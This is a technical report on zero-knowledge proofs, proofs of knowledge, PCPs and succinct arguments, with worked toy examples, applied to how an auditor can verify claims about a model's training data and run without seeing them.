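A prover without a witness can meet at most one of the two challenges unless it opens some commitment in two ways. It therefore passes k rounds with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, however large the circuit. The toy training run needed about 9,000 gates, so each round takes about 108,000 commitments and 40 rounds take 4.3 million, compared with close to a trillion for the three-colouring protocol. The messages still grow with the length of the run.

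A claim about training also has to connect the circuit's inputs to the commitments in the instance. Brassard and colleagues do this by letting the prover show that two commitments contain the same bit, or different bits, without opening either. Pedersen commitments make this easy. A second commitment to 4, with r = 2, is 12. Dividing the first commitment, 3, by 12 modulo 23 cancels the message and leaves h^(5 − 2), which is 6. The prover reveals only the difference 5 − 2 = 3, and the verifier checks that 8³ is 6 and 12 · 6 is 3, both modulo 23. If the two messages were different, a prover who passed this check could compute the discrete logarithm of h.

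### Why no proof is likely to give both guarantees for all of NP

The squares protocol is sound against any prover and keeps its secret from any verifier. Three theorems from the late 1980s make it unlikely that a protocol can do the same for all of NP. They refer to coNP and the polynomial hierarchy. A language is in coNP if its complement is in NP. For example, the set of graphs with no three-colouring is in coNP. The polynomial hierarchy extends NP and coNP to statements that alternate between "there is" and "for every". An NP statement has the form "there is a w that passes this check". A second-level statement may have the form "there is a w such that for every v this check passes", and higher levels alternate more often. If the hierarchy collapses to the second level, every higher-level statement can be rewritten with one "there is" and one "for every".

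- Fortnow, in *The Complexity of Perfect Zero-Knowledge*, shows that if L has a perfect or statistical zero-knowledge proof, then the complement of L has an interactive proof with a constant number of rounds.
- William Aiello and Johan Håstad showed that L itself then also has an interactive proof with a constant number of rounds.
- Ravi Boppana, Håstad and Stathis Zachos showed that if every language in coNP has such a constant-round proof, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to the second level.

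If three-colouring had a statistical zero-knowledge proof, then by Fortnow's theorem a prover could convince a verifier in a constant number of rounds that a graph has no three-colouring. Three-colouring is NP-complete, so every coNP statement translates into a claim that some graph has no three-colouring, and every coNP language would have a constant-round proof. The polynomial hierarchy would then collapse, by the theorem of Boppana, Håstad and Zachos. The same argument applies to every NP-complete language, so none has a statistical zero-knowledge proof unless the hierarchy collapses.

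Håstad (1993), in *Perfect zero knowledge in AM ∩ co-AM*, mentions an error in Fortnow's published proof. The error left Aiello and Håstad's paper with the only published proof of both results, so their paper supports this chain even though their theorem is not a step in it.

Fortnow runs the zero-knowledge simulator on a false instance, where the definition places no requirement on its output. If the simulator produces nonsense or a conversation that ends in rejection, the verifier can see that the instance is false. If it instead produces accepting conversations, their distribution must differ from that of real conversations, which almost always end in rejection when the instance is false. A sufficiently powerful prover can demonstrate this difference.

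Fortnow illustrates this with graphs, but the squares protocol is also an example. Its simulator guesses the coin, draws z, and sets s to z² for heads or z²/y for tails. If y is a square, s does not reveal the guess. If y is not a square, s is a square after heads and a non-square after tails. A verifier can therefore run the simulator, send only s to the prover and ask which guess produced it. A prover that always answers correctly has shown that y is not a square. This is the earlier protocol for non-squares, except for a change in how the verifier draws its random numbers. For other protocols, the prover has to show that one set of possible coin tosses is much larger than another, and Fortnow uses random hash functions for this.

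Fortnow's proof requires that no prover, however powerful, can often make the verifier accept a false instance. An argument does not guarantee this. On a false instance, the simulator may produce exactly the conversations that a prover with unlimited computing power could have with the verifier, so there may be no difference between simulated and real conversations to demonstrate. Brassard and Crepeau describe an apparent paradox. Fortnow's theorem implies that a perfect zero-knowledge protocol for an NP-complete problem would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, yet Brassard, Chaum and Crepeau had already built such a protocol. The results do not conflict, because the two papers meant different things by "protocol".

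Fortnow's theorem applies even when the protocol protects the secret only from verifiers who follow the rules. The theorems cover any protocol that has to work for every public circuit, but they leave open the possibility of a special protocol for a language that is not NP-complete. The relation for one fixed training procedure might define such a language. The theorems also depend on the unproven conjecture that the hierarchy does not collapse. Proving it would show that P differs from NP.

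Brassard and colleagues describe multiparty commitments that are unconditionally secure for everyone if more than two thirds of the participants are honest and every pair has a private channel. A trainer could use such a scheme with a group of auditors, but if enough of them colluded, they could learn its secrets.

### From discrete logarithms to any one-way function

The first statistical zero-knowledge arguments relied on the hardness of particular problems in number theory, while computational zero-knowledge proofs require only that some one-way function exists. Over the next two decades, cryptographers weakened the assumption behind statistically hiding commitments to the existence of collision-resistant hash functions and, separately, to the existence of one-way permutations, which are one-way functions that map no two inputs to the same output.

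*Statistically Hiding Commitments and Statistical Zero-Knowledge Arguments from Any One-Way Function* (Haitner, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) proves that if one-way functions exist, statistically hiding commitments exist, and every language in NP then has a statistical zero-knowledge argument. The assumption cannot be weaker for commitments, because any commitment scheme implies that one-way functions exist.

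The construction starts from a commitment scheme with two phases. The sender commits to and reveals one value in each phase, and the scheme guarantees only that the sender cannot cheat in both. The receiver could pick one phase at random and use it as the real commitment, but a sender who knew the choice could cheat in that phase. To prevent this, the sender must also send a hash of its first value before the receiver chooses, which fixes the phase in which the sender could cheat.

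The four combinations of soundness and secrecy correspond to the classes that Ong, in *Unconditional Relationships within Zero Knowledge*, distinguishes:

| Type of protocol | Sound against provers with | Secret from verifiers with | Available for all of NP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical zero-knowledge proof | unlimited power | unlimited power | only if the hierarchy collapses |
| Computational zero-knowledge proof | unlimited power | polynomial time | if one-way functions exist |
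| Statistical zero-knowledge argument | polynomial time | unlimited power | if one-way functions exist |
| Computational zero-knowledge argument | polynomial time | polynomial time | if one-way functions exist |

One cannot object, then, that statistical zero-knowledge arguments inherently need a stronger assumption than computational zero-knowledge proofs. Both can rest on one-way functions.

Commitments based on weaker assumptions can require more rounds of interaction. The 2021 paper *Distributional Collision Resistance Beyond One-Way Functions* cites a lower bound for statistically hiding commitments that use a one-way function only as a black box, computing its outputs without examining how it works. According to the paper, the number of rounds in such a scheme must grow almost in proportion to the security parameter, which sets how hard the scheme is to break. A Pedersen commitment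 takes one message once g and h are in place.

### How long each guarantee has to last

If only one side can have unconditional protection, the choice depends partly on when an attack would do damage. Brassard and colleagues distinguish cheating in real time from retroactive cheating. To cheat when Pedersen-style commitments are used, a trainer has to find the discrete logarithm before it must answer a challenge it could not otherwise meet. Finding it a week after the auditor accepted would be useless for that audit. An auditor attacking the stored messages of a computational zero-knowledge proof has no such deadline. Brassard and Crepeau imagine that an algorithm could break the assumption in a few months on a Cray supercomputer, which could expose the secrets in such a proof but would have no real consequence for an argument.

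Haitner and colleagues give the same reason for preferring statistical hiding. It is a strong reason for a trainer whose data includes medical records or private messages that remain sensitive for decades.

A second asymmetry is that combining several assumptions strengthens an argument's soundness but weakens the secrecy of a computational zero-knowledge proof. An auditor can ask the trainer to repeat an argument with different commitments, such as one based on discrete logarithms and one based on factoring. To cheat, the trainer would have to break both before the argument ends. Repeating a computational zero-knowledge proof in this way weakens secrecy because an auditor that breaks either commitment learns the secret. Brassard and colleagues describe a remedy that splits each bit at random between commitments of different types, so that an attacker has to break all of them.

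The argument from time does not protect an auditor from a breakthrough that the trainer keeps secret. Soundness depends on what the trainer can do when the protocol runs, and the auditor can judge that only from public knowledge. Brassard and colleagues observe that if the protocol is based on factoring, the verifier can conclude without any assumption that the prover has either a proof of its claim or "hot results on integer factoring". Most auditors would find the first explanation far more plausible, but they would be relying on a judgement about the state of mathematics.

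Arguments that consist of a single stored message face a more serious objection, because their soundness has to last as long as anyone relies on them. A regulator might accept such a file in 2026, and a court might check it in 2046. If someone had broken the underlying assumption in 2040, the file would still pass the check, but so could a forgery made in 2041, and the court would learn little from the check alone.

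The reply is that the court can also ask when the file was made. If it can establish that the regulator held the same file in 2026, the later breakthrough does not matter, because nobody could have used it to make that file. But the evidence for the date must not depend on the broken assumption. A digital signature based on discrete logarithms would no longer prove the date once discrete logarithms were easy to compute, while copies held by several independent institutions would still be evidence of it. This reply works, but it replaces part of the mathematical guarantee with trust in record-keeping.

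Some stored arguments also give the trainer more time to cheat. In the interactive protocol, the verifier can choose a new h for each audit, so the trainer can't start searching for its logarithm until h arrives. If everyone uses one published h, a trainer can search for years before submitting anything.

The commitments in the instance also need a longer guarantee, because a commitment that identifies the data must stay binding until its last use. A trainer may commit to its dataset this year and use the same commitment in audits for the next ten years. If it finds the discrete logarithm in the fifth year, it can open a Pedersen commitment to that dataset as a different dataset in every later audit. The argument from time therefore applies only to commitments that the prover makes and finishes using within a single protocol run.

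The 2026 proposal for frontier training runs does not provide unconditional secrecy. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give a formula for the trainer's initial commitment that adds no random strings to the hashes. Someone with unlimited computing power could therefore find the hidden specification by testing every candidate, so the commitment can at best keep secrets from a verifier with limited computing power. The design's soundness also depends on cryptographic assumptions. In exchange for these limits on secrecy and soundness, the design offers a very short combined proof of about 200 kilobytes.

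## Knowledge soundness, and why it matters when the statement contains a hash

Soundness protects the auditor only from false instances, which are those with no witness. When the instance identifies the private data by a short hash, almost every instance may have a witness, and in that case even a protocol with perfect soundness rules out very few instances.

### How many datasets share one root

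A 256-bit Merkle root can commit to a dataset of 10¹⁴ bits, or 12.5 terabytes. There are 2^(10¹⁴) strings of that length and only 2²⁵⁶ possible roots, so on average 2^(10¹⁴ − 256) datasets share each root. Nearly all of these datasets are gibberish, but a relation with no condition on where the data came from accepts them too.

Suppose the instance contains one root for the data and another for the final weights, and the claim is that some dataset with the first root trains to weights with the second root. If both roots behave like random values, a given dataset matches the pair with probability 2⁻⁵¹². Among 2^(10¹⁴) possible datasets, the expected number of matches is 2^(10¹⁴ − 512), so the claim is probably true for nearly every pair of roots, including a pair the trainer chose at random.

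This count is heuristic because it treats the root of a training run's result as random, which nobody has proven for any real hash function and training rule. The count fails for a rule that ignores the data, because every dataset then leads to the same weights. It also fails if the data, the start weights and the random seed are all public, because the declared rule then leads to only one set of final weights and one root. Conditions on public numbers also still apply, so the toy run, with its ten operations, cannot meet a limit of 8, whatever data the commitments hide.

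With Pedersen commitments, the same conclusion follows without a heuristic. Every Pedersen commitment has an opening for every message, so any three group elements are commitments to some data, start weight and end weight that obey the toy rule. A verifier that accepted whenever the three values belonged to the group would therefore have a soundness error of zero.

In *Zero Knowledge Proofs of Identity* (1987), Feige, Fiat and Shamir describe the same defect in number theory. Every integer has a complete factorisation, so proving that one exists is meaningless, and the only surprising claim is that the prover knows it. They point out that ordinary soundness cannot express this claim because it sorts instances into true and false, whereas the verifier should accept or reject the same instance depending on who is making the claim.

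The difference matters whenever someone can copy an instance. Bellare and Goldreich give the example of a user, Alice, who logs in to a computer by proving that she knows a square root of a number registered under her name. The root exists no matter who is logging in, so a proof of its existence would admit anyone. A rival who has never seen a trainer's data could likewise copy the trainer's published root hashes and truthfully claim that some dataset matches them.

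### Computing the witness from the prover

The remedy is to require that the prover know a witness. In 1985, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff suggested in passing how to define "know" mathematically. A prover knows a witness if an efficient algorithm, called the extractor, can compute one when given control over the prover. Unlike an auditor, the extractor can return the prover to an earlier point in the conversation and ask a different question.

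The usual small example is Schnorr's protocol, in which the prover shows that it knows a discrete logarithm. It can use the group from the Pedersen example, the eleven powers of 2 modulo 23. The prover's secret is 7, and the public value is 2⁷ mod 23 = 13. Anyone can confirm that 13 is a power of 2 by checking that 13¹¹ mod 23 = 1, so the prover only has to show that it knows the exponent.

1. The prover draws a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. Here the nonce is 3, and the prover sends 2³ = 8.
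2. The verifier sends a random challenge e between 0 and 10.
3. The prover answers with z = 3 + 7e modulo 11, and the verifier checks that 2ᶻ equals 8 · 13ᵉ modulo 23.

If the challenge is 2, the answer is 17 modulo 11, which is 6, and both sides of the check come to 18. The extractor now resets the prover to the moment after it sent 8 and sends the challenge 5. The answer is 38 modulo 11, which is 5, and both sides come to 9. Subtracting one answer from the other cancels the nonce and leaves the secret times the difference between the challenges:

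secret = (6 − 5) / (2 − 5) = 1/8 = 7 modulo 11,

since 8 · 7 = 56, which is one more than a multiple of 11.

A real verifier gets only one answer for each nonce. If a prover reused a nonce in two audits, the same subtraction would reveal its secret.

A prover who does not know the secret can still prepare for one challenge by guessing e, picking z at random, and sending 2ᶻ/13ᵉ as the first message. This passes if the guess was right, which happens with probability 1/11. Any prover with a higher chance of success must, for some first messages, be able to answer two different challenges, and those two answers are enough to compute the secret.

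The squares protocol has an extractor of the same kind. With the earlier numbers, the answers to heads and tails are 2,000 and 1,441, and dividing the second by the first modulo 8,633 gives the root 100. The earlier soundness argument used this division to show that a prover cannot have both answers unless a root exists, and the extractor uses it to compute that root.

### The definition and the knowledge error

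Bellare and Goldreich give the definition that became standard. Let p(x) be the probability that a prover P convinces the verifier on instance x. The verifier has knowledge error κ for the relation R if there are an extractor K and a constant c such that the following holds for every prover P and every x that has a witness. Whenever p(x) > κ(x), K outputs a witness for x in an expected number of steps of at most

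|x|ᶜ / (p(x) − κ(x)).

K receives x and can obtain P's next message after any conversation it chooses, but it does not receive P's private input or random choices. The definition also requires that some prover can always convince the verifier when a witness exists.

The knowledge error is roughly the chance that the verifier accepts a prover that knows nothing useful. For one round of the squares protocol, this error is ½. If a prover passes a round with probability ¾, the extractor needs at most 4|x|ᶜ steps on average. At probability 0.51 the limit rises to 100|x|ᶜ, and at ½ the definition gives no guarantee. Bellare and Goldreich prove that m repetitions in sequence reduce the error to about κᵐ. The toy Schnorr protocol needs twelve rounds to bring the error below 2⁻⁴⁰, but one round is enough in a group with about 2²⁵⁶ elements.

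Two earlier definitions appeared in 1987. Feige and colleagues required an extractor to succeed with overwhelming probability whenever the prover's chance of acceptance is above 1/|x|ᵃ, but allowed a different extractor for each a. Tompa and Woll (1987), in *Random Self-Reducibility and Zero Knowledge Interactive Proofs of Possession of Information*, limited the probability that the verifier accepts but an algorithm given the prover's private input, coin tosses and received messages fails to compute a witness. Bellare and Goldreich objected that such definitions leave a gap when a prover's chance is 1/|x|ᵏ and k varies between instances without limit. No single extractor has to work on all of these instances, even though the prover succeeds too often to ignore. Their own definition closes the gap by letting the extractor's running time grow as the prover's chance shrinks.

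Their definition still relies on average running time, so an extractor may occasionally run for a very long time. In *Strong Proofs of Knowledge*, Goldreich later proposed a stricter version in which every machine stops within a fixed polynomial time.

Bellare and Goldreich deliberately place no requirement on instances without a witness. A protocol can therefore meet their definition and still accept false statements, so an auditor needs soundness as a separate condition. The auditor relies mostly on knowledge soundness to check a claim about hidden data, but entirely on ordinary soundness to reject the claim that ten operations fit under a limit of 8.

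A protocol that satisfies the definition against every prover is a proof of knowledge. In an argument of knowledge, the extractor must succeed only with polynomial-time provers, and only on sufficiently long instances.

### Extractors for every NP relation

Feige and colleagues show that every NP relation has a proof of knowledge that is zero-knowledge under the definition of Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff. The proof need not meet Feige and colleagues' own stricter definition, which does not let the simulator assume that a witness exists. They use a protocol by Manuel Blum for graphs with a Hamiltonian cycle, a closed route that visits every vertex once. In each round, the prover commits to a disguised version of the problem and the verifier asks one of two questions. Correct answers to both questions about the same commitments reveal the cycle, unless the prover has used an improper encryption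 method.

With 40 rounds there are 2⁴⁰ possible sequences of questions, which form a tree that branches in two at every round. If the prover, with its random choices fixed, can never answer both questions at the same point, then at most one path through the tree leads to acceptance, and its chance of being accepted is at most 2⁻⁴⁰. A prover with a better chance must be able to answer both questions at some point in the tree. The extractor finds such a point by repeatedly resetting the prover and trying other questions. This search is fast when a reasonable share of the paths leads to acceptance.

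Feige and colleagues warn that a prover can "know" the witness in this sense without being "aware" of it. The witness might be in an inaccessible part of the prover's program, or emerge only from a complicated calculation on the results of many runs. An accepted audit therefore does not show that the trainer has the dataset in a file. They also warn that the verifier sees only one outcome, not the prover's probability of success. One acceptance is circumstantial evidence that this probability is high, and the extraction guarantee applies only if it is.

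The extractor also treats everything that produces the answers as a single prover. If the trainer forwards the auditor's questions to a contractor that holds the data, the extractor recovers the data from the two together. The rival that copied the published roots would fail alone but could pass by relaying the questions to the original trainer.

### From some dataset to one dataset

For training, the extractor has to return the private record of the run. Melissaris and colleagues require, for their XGBoost relation, that a prover with a valid proof "know" a dataset and a model that training on it produces. This excludes the trainer who tossed coins to get its roots, since it has no dataset for the extractor to find. Extraction alone does not guarantee that the trainer uses the same dataset every time.

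The hash function provides this second guarantee. Suppose a trainer passes one audit in March and another in September, both with the same data root. Running the extractor on the March prover gives a dataset D, and running it on the September prover gives D′. If D and D′ differ, comparing their Merkle trees reveals a collision in the hash function. The two provers, the extractor and this comparison therefore form a program that finds collisions. If no efficient program can find collisions, D and D′ are the same, except with negligible probability.

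The argument needs both knowledge soundness and collision resistance. Ordinary soundness establishes only that a matching dataset exists, whereas collision resistance limits which datasets anyone can find. Existence claims proved in March and September could each be true because of some dataset that nobody will ever compute. The extractor produces an actual dataset for each accepted claim, and collision resistance applies to those datasets.

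Extraction multiplies the collision finder's running time. If the extractor runs each of the two provers a million times, the collision finder needs two million runs, and the hash function must stay collision resistant against attacks that do at least that much work. A bound on the average running time is enough, because a program stopped at twice its average time has finished with probability at least ½.

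The same reasoning applies when the trainer proves the steps of one run separately. Suppose the toy trainer "hashed" each weight to its hundredths digit. It could prove that the first step takes the weight from 0 to 0.20, then start the second step from 0.30, which collides with 0.20 because both have the digit 0, and prove that the rule leads to 0.78. Both proofs would be correct and the hashes would match, but no single run goes from 0 to 0.78 on these data. The argument for knowledge soundness in the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore relies on extracting a witness from each audited step and using the binding property to join neighbouring steps.

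### Why a strict proof inside does not make the whole a proof

Suppose the inner protocol is a proof of knowledge in the strict sense, valid even against provers with unlimited computing power. Bellare and Goldreich's definition covers such provers and guarantees that the extractor will get some valid witness from them. Feige and colleagues thought the idea of such a prover's knowledge was empty, because the prover "knows everything about its inputs by definition", but Bellare and Goldreich disagreed.

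That witness need not be the data to which the trainer originally committed. By the heuristic count, a prover with unlimited computing power could find another dataset that has the same root and satisfies the auditor's conditions, then follow the protocol honestly. The extractor would return this substitute dataset, which is a valid witness, so soundness and knowledge soundness would both hold. But the root binds the prover to the original data only if the prover's computing power is limited. The combined claim, that the original dataset has the property, therefore has only the security of an argument.

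How much computation a trainer needs to cheat depends on whether it starts before or after the root is fixed. With a 256-bit hash, finding a second dataset that matches a fixed root takes about 2²⁵⁶ hash evaluations by brute force. A trainer that plans to cheat before publishing the root can choose both datasets, so any collision is enough, and finding one takes about 2¹²⁸ evaluations. An auditor should assume the second case, because the trainer normally computes its own root.

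*Multi-collision Resistance* studies hash functions that satisfy a weaker assumption than collision resistance: finding two inputs with the same output may be possible, but finding many is infeasible. With such a function, the trainer could switch between a few datasets that have the same hash, but could not find many of them.

### A commitment as long as the data

A statistically binding commitment avoids the problem because, except with negligible probability, at most one dataset fits it. The claim that some committed dataset trains to the committed model is then a real claim about that dataset. A strict proof of it would be sound against any trainer. If the protocol were also a proof of knowledge, a rival without access to the data could not reuse the commitment.

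A commitment that fixes only one dataset must be long. Different datasets need different commitments, so 2^(10¹⁴) datasets need at least that many commitments, and writing one down takes about 10¹⁴ bits. Letting the auditor choose the hash function at random does not help, because every function that shortens its input has collisions. The commitment can be shorter only if the relation restricts the data, for instance to datasets that a public program can unpack from a compressed file.

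Sending the dataset alone is inconvenient but possible. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, the trainer could send 12.5 terabytes in under three hours. But if the trainer commits to every intermediate state, the snapshots of the weights in the Llama 3.1 example come to 810 petabytes over a million steps, which would take about 20 years to send over the same connection. A design that proves the whole run at once could leave these snapshots out of the instance, because the data, start weights, random seed and rule determine them.

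A binding commitment also weakens secrecy, because it can hide the data only from an auditor with limited computing power. The auditor would in effect hold an encrypted copy of the entire dataset.

### Data invented after the training

Even when the extractor returns a single dataset, the trainer may not have used it to produce the model. In the toy run, the data points (1, 2) and (2, 3) take the weight from 0 to 0.72, but so do (1, 7.2) and (1, 0.72). At (1, 7.2), the prediction is 0 and the error is −7.2, so the weight moves to 0.72. The prediction at (1, 0.72) is then already correct, so the weight does not change.

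A trainer that used the first pair could therefore invent the second pair afterwards, commit to it and prove that it leads to the committed end weight. The proof is valid because the trainer knows the invented data and the data satisfy every condition of the relation. For one weight, the trainer only has to choose a = 1 and set b to ten times the desired weight. Knowledge soundness does not address how hard this would be for a large network, which is a question about optimisation.

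The obvious precaution is to make the trainer commit to its data before training. If the root for (1, 2) and (2, 3) is already public, the trainer cannot later substitute the invented pair without finding a collision. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues require the trainer to publish the roots of the dataset and starting weights, and a hash of the training specification, before the run. The auditor then picks random entries from the committed dataset, and the trainer must prove a full training step on them. The design also records network traffic independently, because a trainer that produced all the evidence could fabricate consistent commitments for "phantom computations".

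A trainer could still train in secret first, invent data that lead to the same weights, then publish a root and carry out the declared run under observation. The commitment would predate the observed run, and the extractor would return the data used in that run. The secret run would not appear in the instance or the witness.

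## Short arguments and the limits on short proofs, 1992 to 2001

The zero-knowledge protocols of the 1980s hide the witness but do not shorten it. Micali (2000), in *Computationally Sound Proofs*, points out that the arguments of Brassard, Chaum and Crepeau require more communication than sending the witness. Cramer and Damgård (1997), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Finite Field Arithmetic*, reduced the worst-case communication for arithmetic circuits to that of revealing the inputs. This is still far too much for an auditor when the witness includes 810 petabytes of weight snapshots, as in the Llama 3.1 example.

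In the early 1990s, cryptographers found arguments whose messages are much shorter than the witness. Complexity theorists then gave strong evidence that proofs in the strict sense cannot be this short for all of NP.

### Rewriting a record so that errors spread

If one step in a million is wrong, an auditor who checks a random step finds the error with probability one in a million. The short arguments therefore start by rewriting the record so that a single wrong step affects almost all of it.

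The toy run can show the idea, with its data public for the moment. Its weights 0, 0.2 and 0.72 are the values at x = 0, 1 and 2 of the polynomial

W(x) = 0.04x + 0.16x².

Similarly, A(x) = 1 + x gives the two inputs, 1 and 2, at x = 0 and 1, and B(x) = 2 + x gives the correct answers, 2 and 3. Now let

E(x) = W(x + 1) − W(x) + 0.1 · (W(x)A(x) − B(x)) · A(x).

E(0) and E(1) are the amounts by which the first and second steps depart from the training rule. Both are zero in an honest run. A polynomial that is zero at 0 and 1 is a multiple of x(x − 1), so E(x) = x(x − 1)Q(x) for some polynomial Q. Here, Q(x) = 0.016x² + 0.052x − 0.024.

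The trainer writes out tables of W and Q for every whole number from 0 to 1,000. The auditor reads W(0) and W(2) to check that the run starts and ends where the trainer claims. It then picks a random x below 1,000, reads W(x), W(x + 1) and Q(x), and checks the equation. At x = 10, the three entries are 16.4, 19.8 and 2.096, and both sides equal 188.64.

If the trainer claims an end weight of 0.90, E(1) is 0.18, but x(x − 1)Q(x) is zero at x = 1 whatever Q is, so the two sides are different polynomials. Neither has degree above 4, so they agree at no more than 4 values of x, and the auditor catches the lie with probability at least 99.6%, compared with 50% when opening one of the two steps at random.

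For a run of T steps, the two sides have degree at most 3T − 2. With a million steps and tables of 300 million entries, one check misses a single wrong step with probability below 1%. Practical systems do this arithmetic modulo a prime, which stops the numbers from growing.

The example assumes that the tables contain the values of low-degree polynomials. A cheating trainer could copy the honest tables and change only the entry W(2) to 0.90. The equation would then fail at just two places, x = 1 and x = 2. A complete construction therefore also tests whether each table agrees almost everywhere with a low-degree polynomial, again by checking a few random places. It reads important values in a way that tolerates isolated false entries. The original constructions used polynomials in many variables.

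### The PCP theorem

Two groups published such constructions in 1991: László Babai, Lance Fortnow, Leonid Levin and Mario Szegedy, and Uriel Feige, Shafi Goldwasser, László Lovász, Shmuel Safra and Szegedy. The rewritten witness is a probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP. In Micali's formulation, every language in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm that rewrites a witness w for an instance x as a string w′, and a randomised polynomial-time checker that reads at most Q(log n) bits of w′. Here n is the length of x and Q is a fixed polynomial. The two algorithms satisfy the following conditions:

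- If w is a valid witness for x, the checker always accepts w′.
- If x is false, the checker rejects every string with probability at least ½.

The name "PCP theorem" usually refers to a stronger 1992 result by Sanjeev Arora, Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Szegedy, which built on work by Arora and Safra. Their checker reads a constant number of bits, however long the instance is, and tosses only O(log n) coins.

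The second condition covers every string, even one written by a prover with unlimited computing power, so a PCP does not depend on cryptography. Forty independent checks reduce the error to 2⁻⁴⁰. The checker must know the instance, however. In the toy example the auditor computed A(10) and B(10) from two data points, but with a million data points the auditor would have to read all of them. Babai and colleagues avoided this by assuming that the input already comes in an error-correcting format.

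### Kilian's protocol

A PCP reduces checking but not communication, because w′ is longer than w. Micali notes that an auditor who wants to be sure of reading the i-th bit has to receive the whole string and keep track of the order of its bits. If the auditor instead asks the trainer for individual bits, the trainer can make up answers that fit the question. For example, if asked about x = 10 in the toy run, it could reply that W(10) = 0, W(11) = 13.2 and Q(10) = 0, which satisfies the equation even if the trainer has no tables.

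The trainer must therefore fix the whole string before it learns the question, and a Merkle root lets it do so in 32 bytes. Kilian (1992), in *A Note on Efficient Zero-Knowledge Proofs and Arguments*, built an argument for all of NP on this idea, and Micali found essentially the same construction independently, without the zero-knowledge part. Leaving that part aside, the protocol has four messages:

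1. The verifier picks a hash function at random from an agreed family and sends its description.
2. The prover rewrites its witness as w′, builds a Merkle tree with w′ at the leaves, and sends the root.
3. The verifier sends random coins, which determine the positions that the PCP checker will read.
4. The prover sends the values at those positions, each with its path of hashes.

The verifier recomputes the root from every path and then runs the checker on the opened values.

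This is sound because a prover that often passes on a false instance would reveal a collision in the hash function. An extractor could repeatedly reset the prover to the moment after it sent the root and collect its answers about different positions. If the prover always opened each position to the same value, the answers would form a single string that the checker accepts too often, which the PCP theorem rules out. So the prover must sometimes open the same position to two different values, which gives the extractor a collision.

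The same resetting can produce a witness if the rewriting allows the witness to be decoded. In the toy run, any three entries from the table of W determine the polynomial and therefore all three weights. But this also means that two honest checks can reveal the whole run to the auditor. One remedy is to keep the openings hidden and use an older zero-knowledge protocol to prove that the prover has openings that match the root and satisfy the checker. This claim is small enough for the older protocols to be practical.

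### The sizes

A rewritten witness with 2⁴⁰ leaves of 32 bytes each would hold about 35 terabytes and take nearly eight hours to send at 10 gigabits per second. The path for one leaf has 40 hashes of 32 bytes, or 1,280 bytes. A hundred openings need 128 kilobytes of hashes, plus 3.2 kilobytes for the leaves themselves. The auditor receives less than one 200-millionth as much data as the full witness contains. Doubling the witness's length adds one hash to each path, or 3.2 kilobytes in total.

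The number of openings an auditor needs depends on the PCP, so 100 is only an illustration. In any case, the amount of hash data grows slowly with the size of the run. If the record of the Llama 3.1 run had one leaf for each of its 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the tree would have 85 levels, and 100 openings would need 272 kilobytes of hashes.

For a frontier-scale run, the trainer's work is a far greater obstacle than the length of the messages. A tree with 2⁴⁰ leaves takes about 2.2 trillion hash evaluations, or 37 minutes at a billion per second. The Llama tree would need about two hashes per floating-point operation, and one evaluation of a function such as SHA-256 takes more than a thousand elementary operations, so building the tree would take thousands of times as much computation as the training, even before writing the PCP. Storage is also a problem. Valiant's *Incrementally Verifiable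 Computation or Proofs of Knowledge Imply Time/Space Efficiency* later presented a non-interactive system whose prover needs time nearly proportional to that of the original computation and memory polynomial in the original memory.

### Micali's non-interactive version

In Kilian's protocol, the verifier contributes only randomness after the prover sends the root. Micali replaced this randomness with the output of a random oracle, an idealised hash function that returns an independent random value for each new input. The prover applies the oracle to the root to get the positions, then combines the root and the openings into a single string. Any auditor can check this string later without contacting the trainer. Micali called the string a computationally sound proof, or CS proof, which this report calls an argument.

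His definition covers claims of the form "program M, run on input x, outputs y after t steps", with t written in binary. Let q = (M, x, y, t) and let k be a security parameter. The length of the CS proof and the time to check it are polynomial in |q| and k, so as t increases they grow only polynomially in log t. The prover's time is polynomial in t, |q| and k. If the claim is false, a prover that makes at most 2^(c₅k) calls to the oracle succeeds with probability at most 2^(−c₆k), where c₅ and c₆ are positive constants. The definition must limit the calls because each one gives a cheating prover another attempt, but it places no other limit on the prover's computing power.

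Micali's construction needs no unproven assumption if it uses a true random oracle. In practice, an ordinary hash function replaces the oracle, and the security proof does not establish whether this is safe.

Micali called his system "deliberately inconsistent" because false claims can have CS proofs that nobody will ever find. He imagined someone on a beach finding a pattern in the sand that spells out a CS proof of a favourite statement. If wind and waves made the pattern, it is in effect the result of a search lasting a few billion years, and such a search will almost certainly not find a proof of a false claim if the security parameter k is large enough. A CS proof therefore convinces only someone who believes that the process behind it had limited computing power, whereas an NP witness is convincing however it was produced.

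Limiting the prover also lets a fast verifier check a wider range of claims. For a suitable choice of k, a CS prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any statement decidable in exponential time. An interactive proof in the strict sense can do this only for statements decidable with polynomial memory, which most complexity theorists believe are a smaller class.

### Why a short strict proof would make the problem easy

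Whether strict proofs could be equally short was the question that Goldreich and Håstad (1997), in *On the Complexity of Interactive Proofs with Bounded Communication*, took up. They consider proofs in which the verifier accepts true instances with probability at least ⅔ and false ones with probability at most ⅓. If a language L has such a proof within some limit c(n), where n is the instance's length, then L can be decided without a prover in the time given here:

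| What is at most c | Time to decide L |
|---|---|
| all communication, and the verifier's coin tosses | 2^O(c) · poly(n), deterministic |
| all communication | 2^O(c) · poly(n), randomised |
| the prover's bits, if the verifier's coins are public | 2^O(c log c) · poly(n), randomised |
| the prover's bits | 2^O(c log c) · poly(n), randomised, with an oracle for NP |

In a public-coin protocol, such as Kilian's, the verifier sends all its coin tosses and nothing else. An NP oracle decides in one step whether a given string belongs to a given NP language.

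The proofs treat the protocol as a game tree. Each node is a partial conversation, and its branches are the possible next messages. The value of a complete conversation is the probability that the verifier accepts it. The value of an earlier node is the largest value among its branches if the prover moves next, or the average of their values, weighted by the probability of each message, if the verifier does. The value at the start is then the highest probability of acceptance that any prover can achieve, so it is at least ⅔ for a true instance and at most ⅓ for a false one. Anyone who can estimate this value can decide the instance without a prover.

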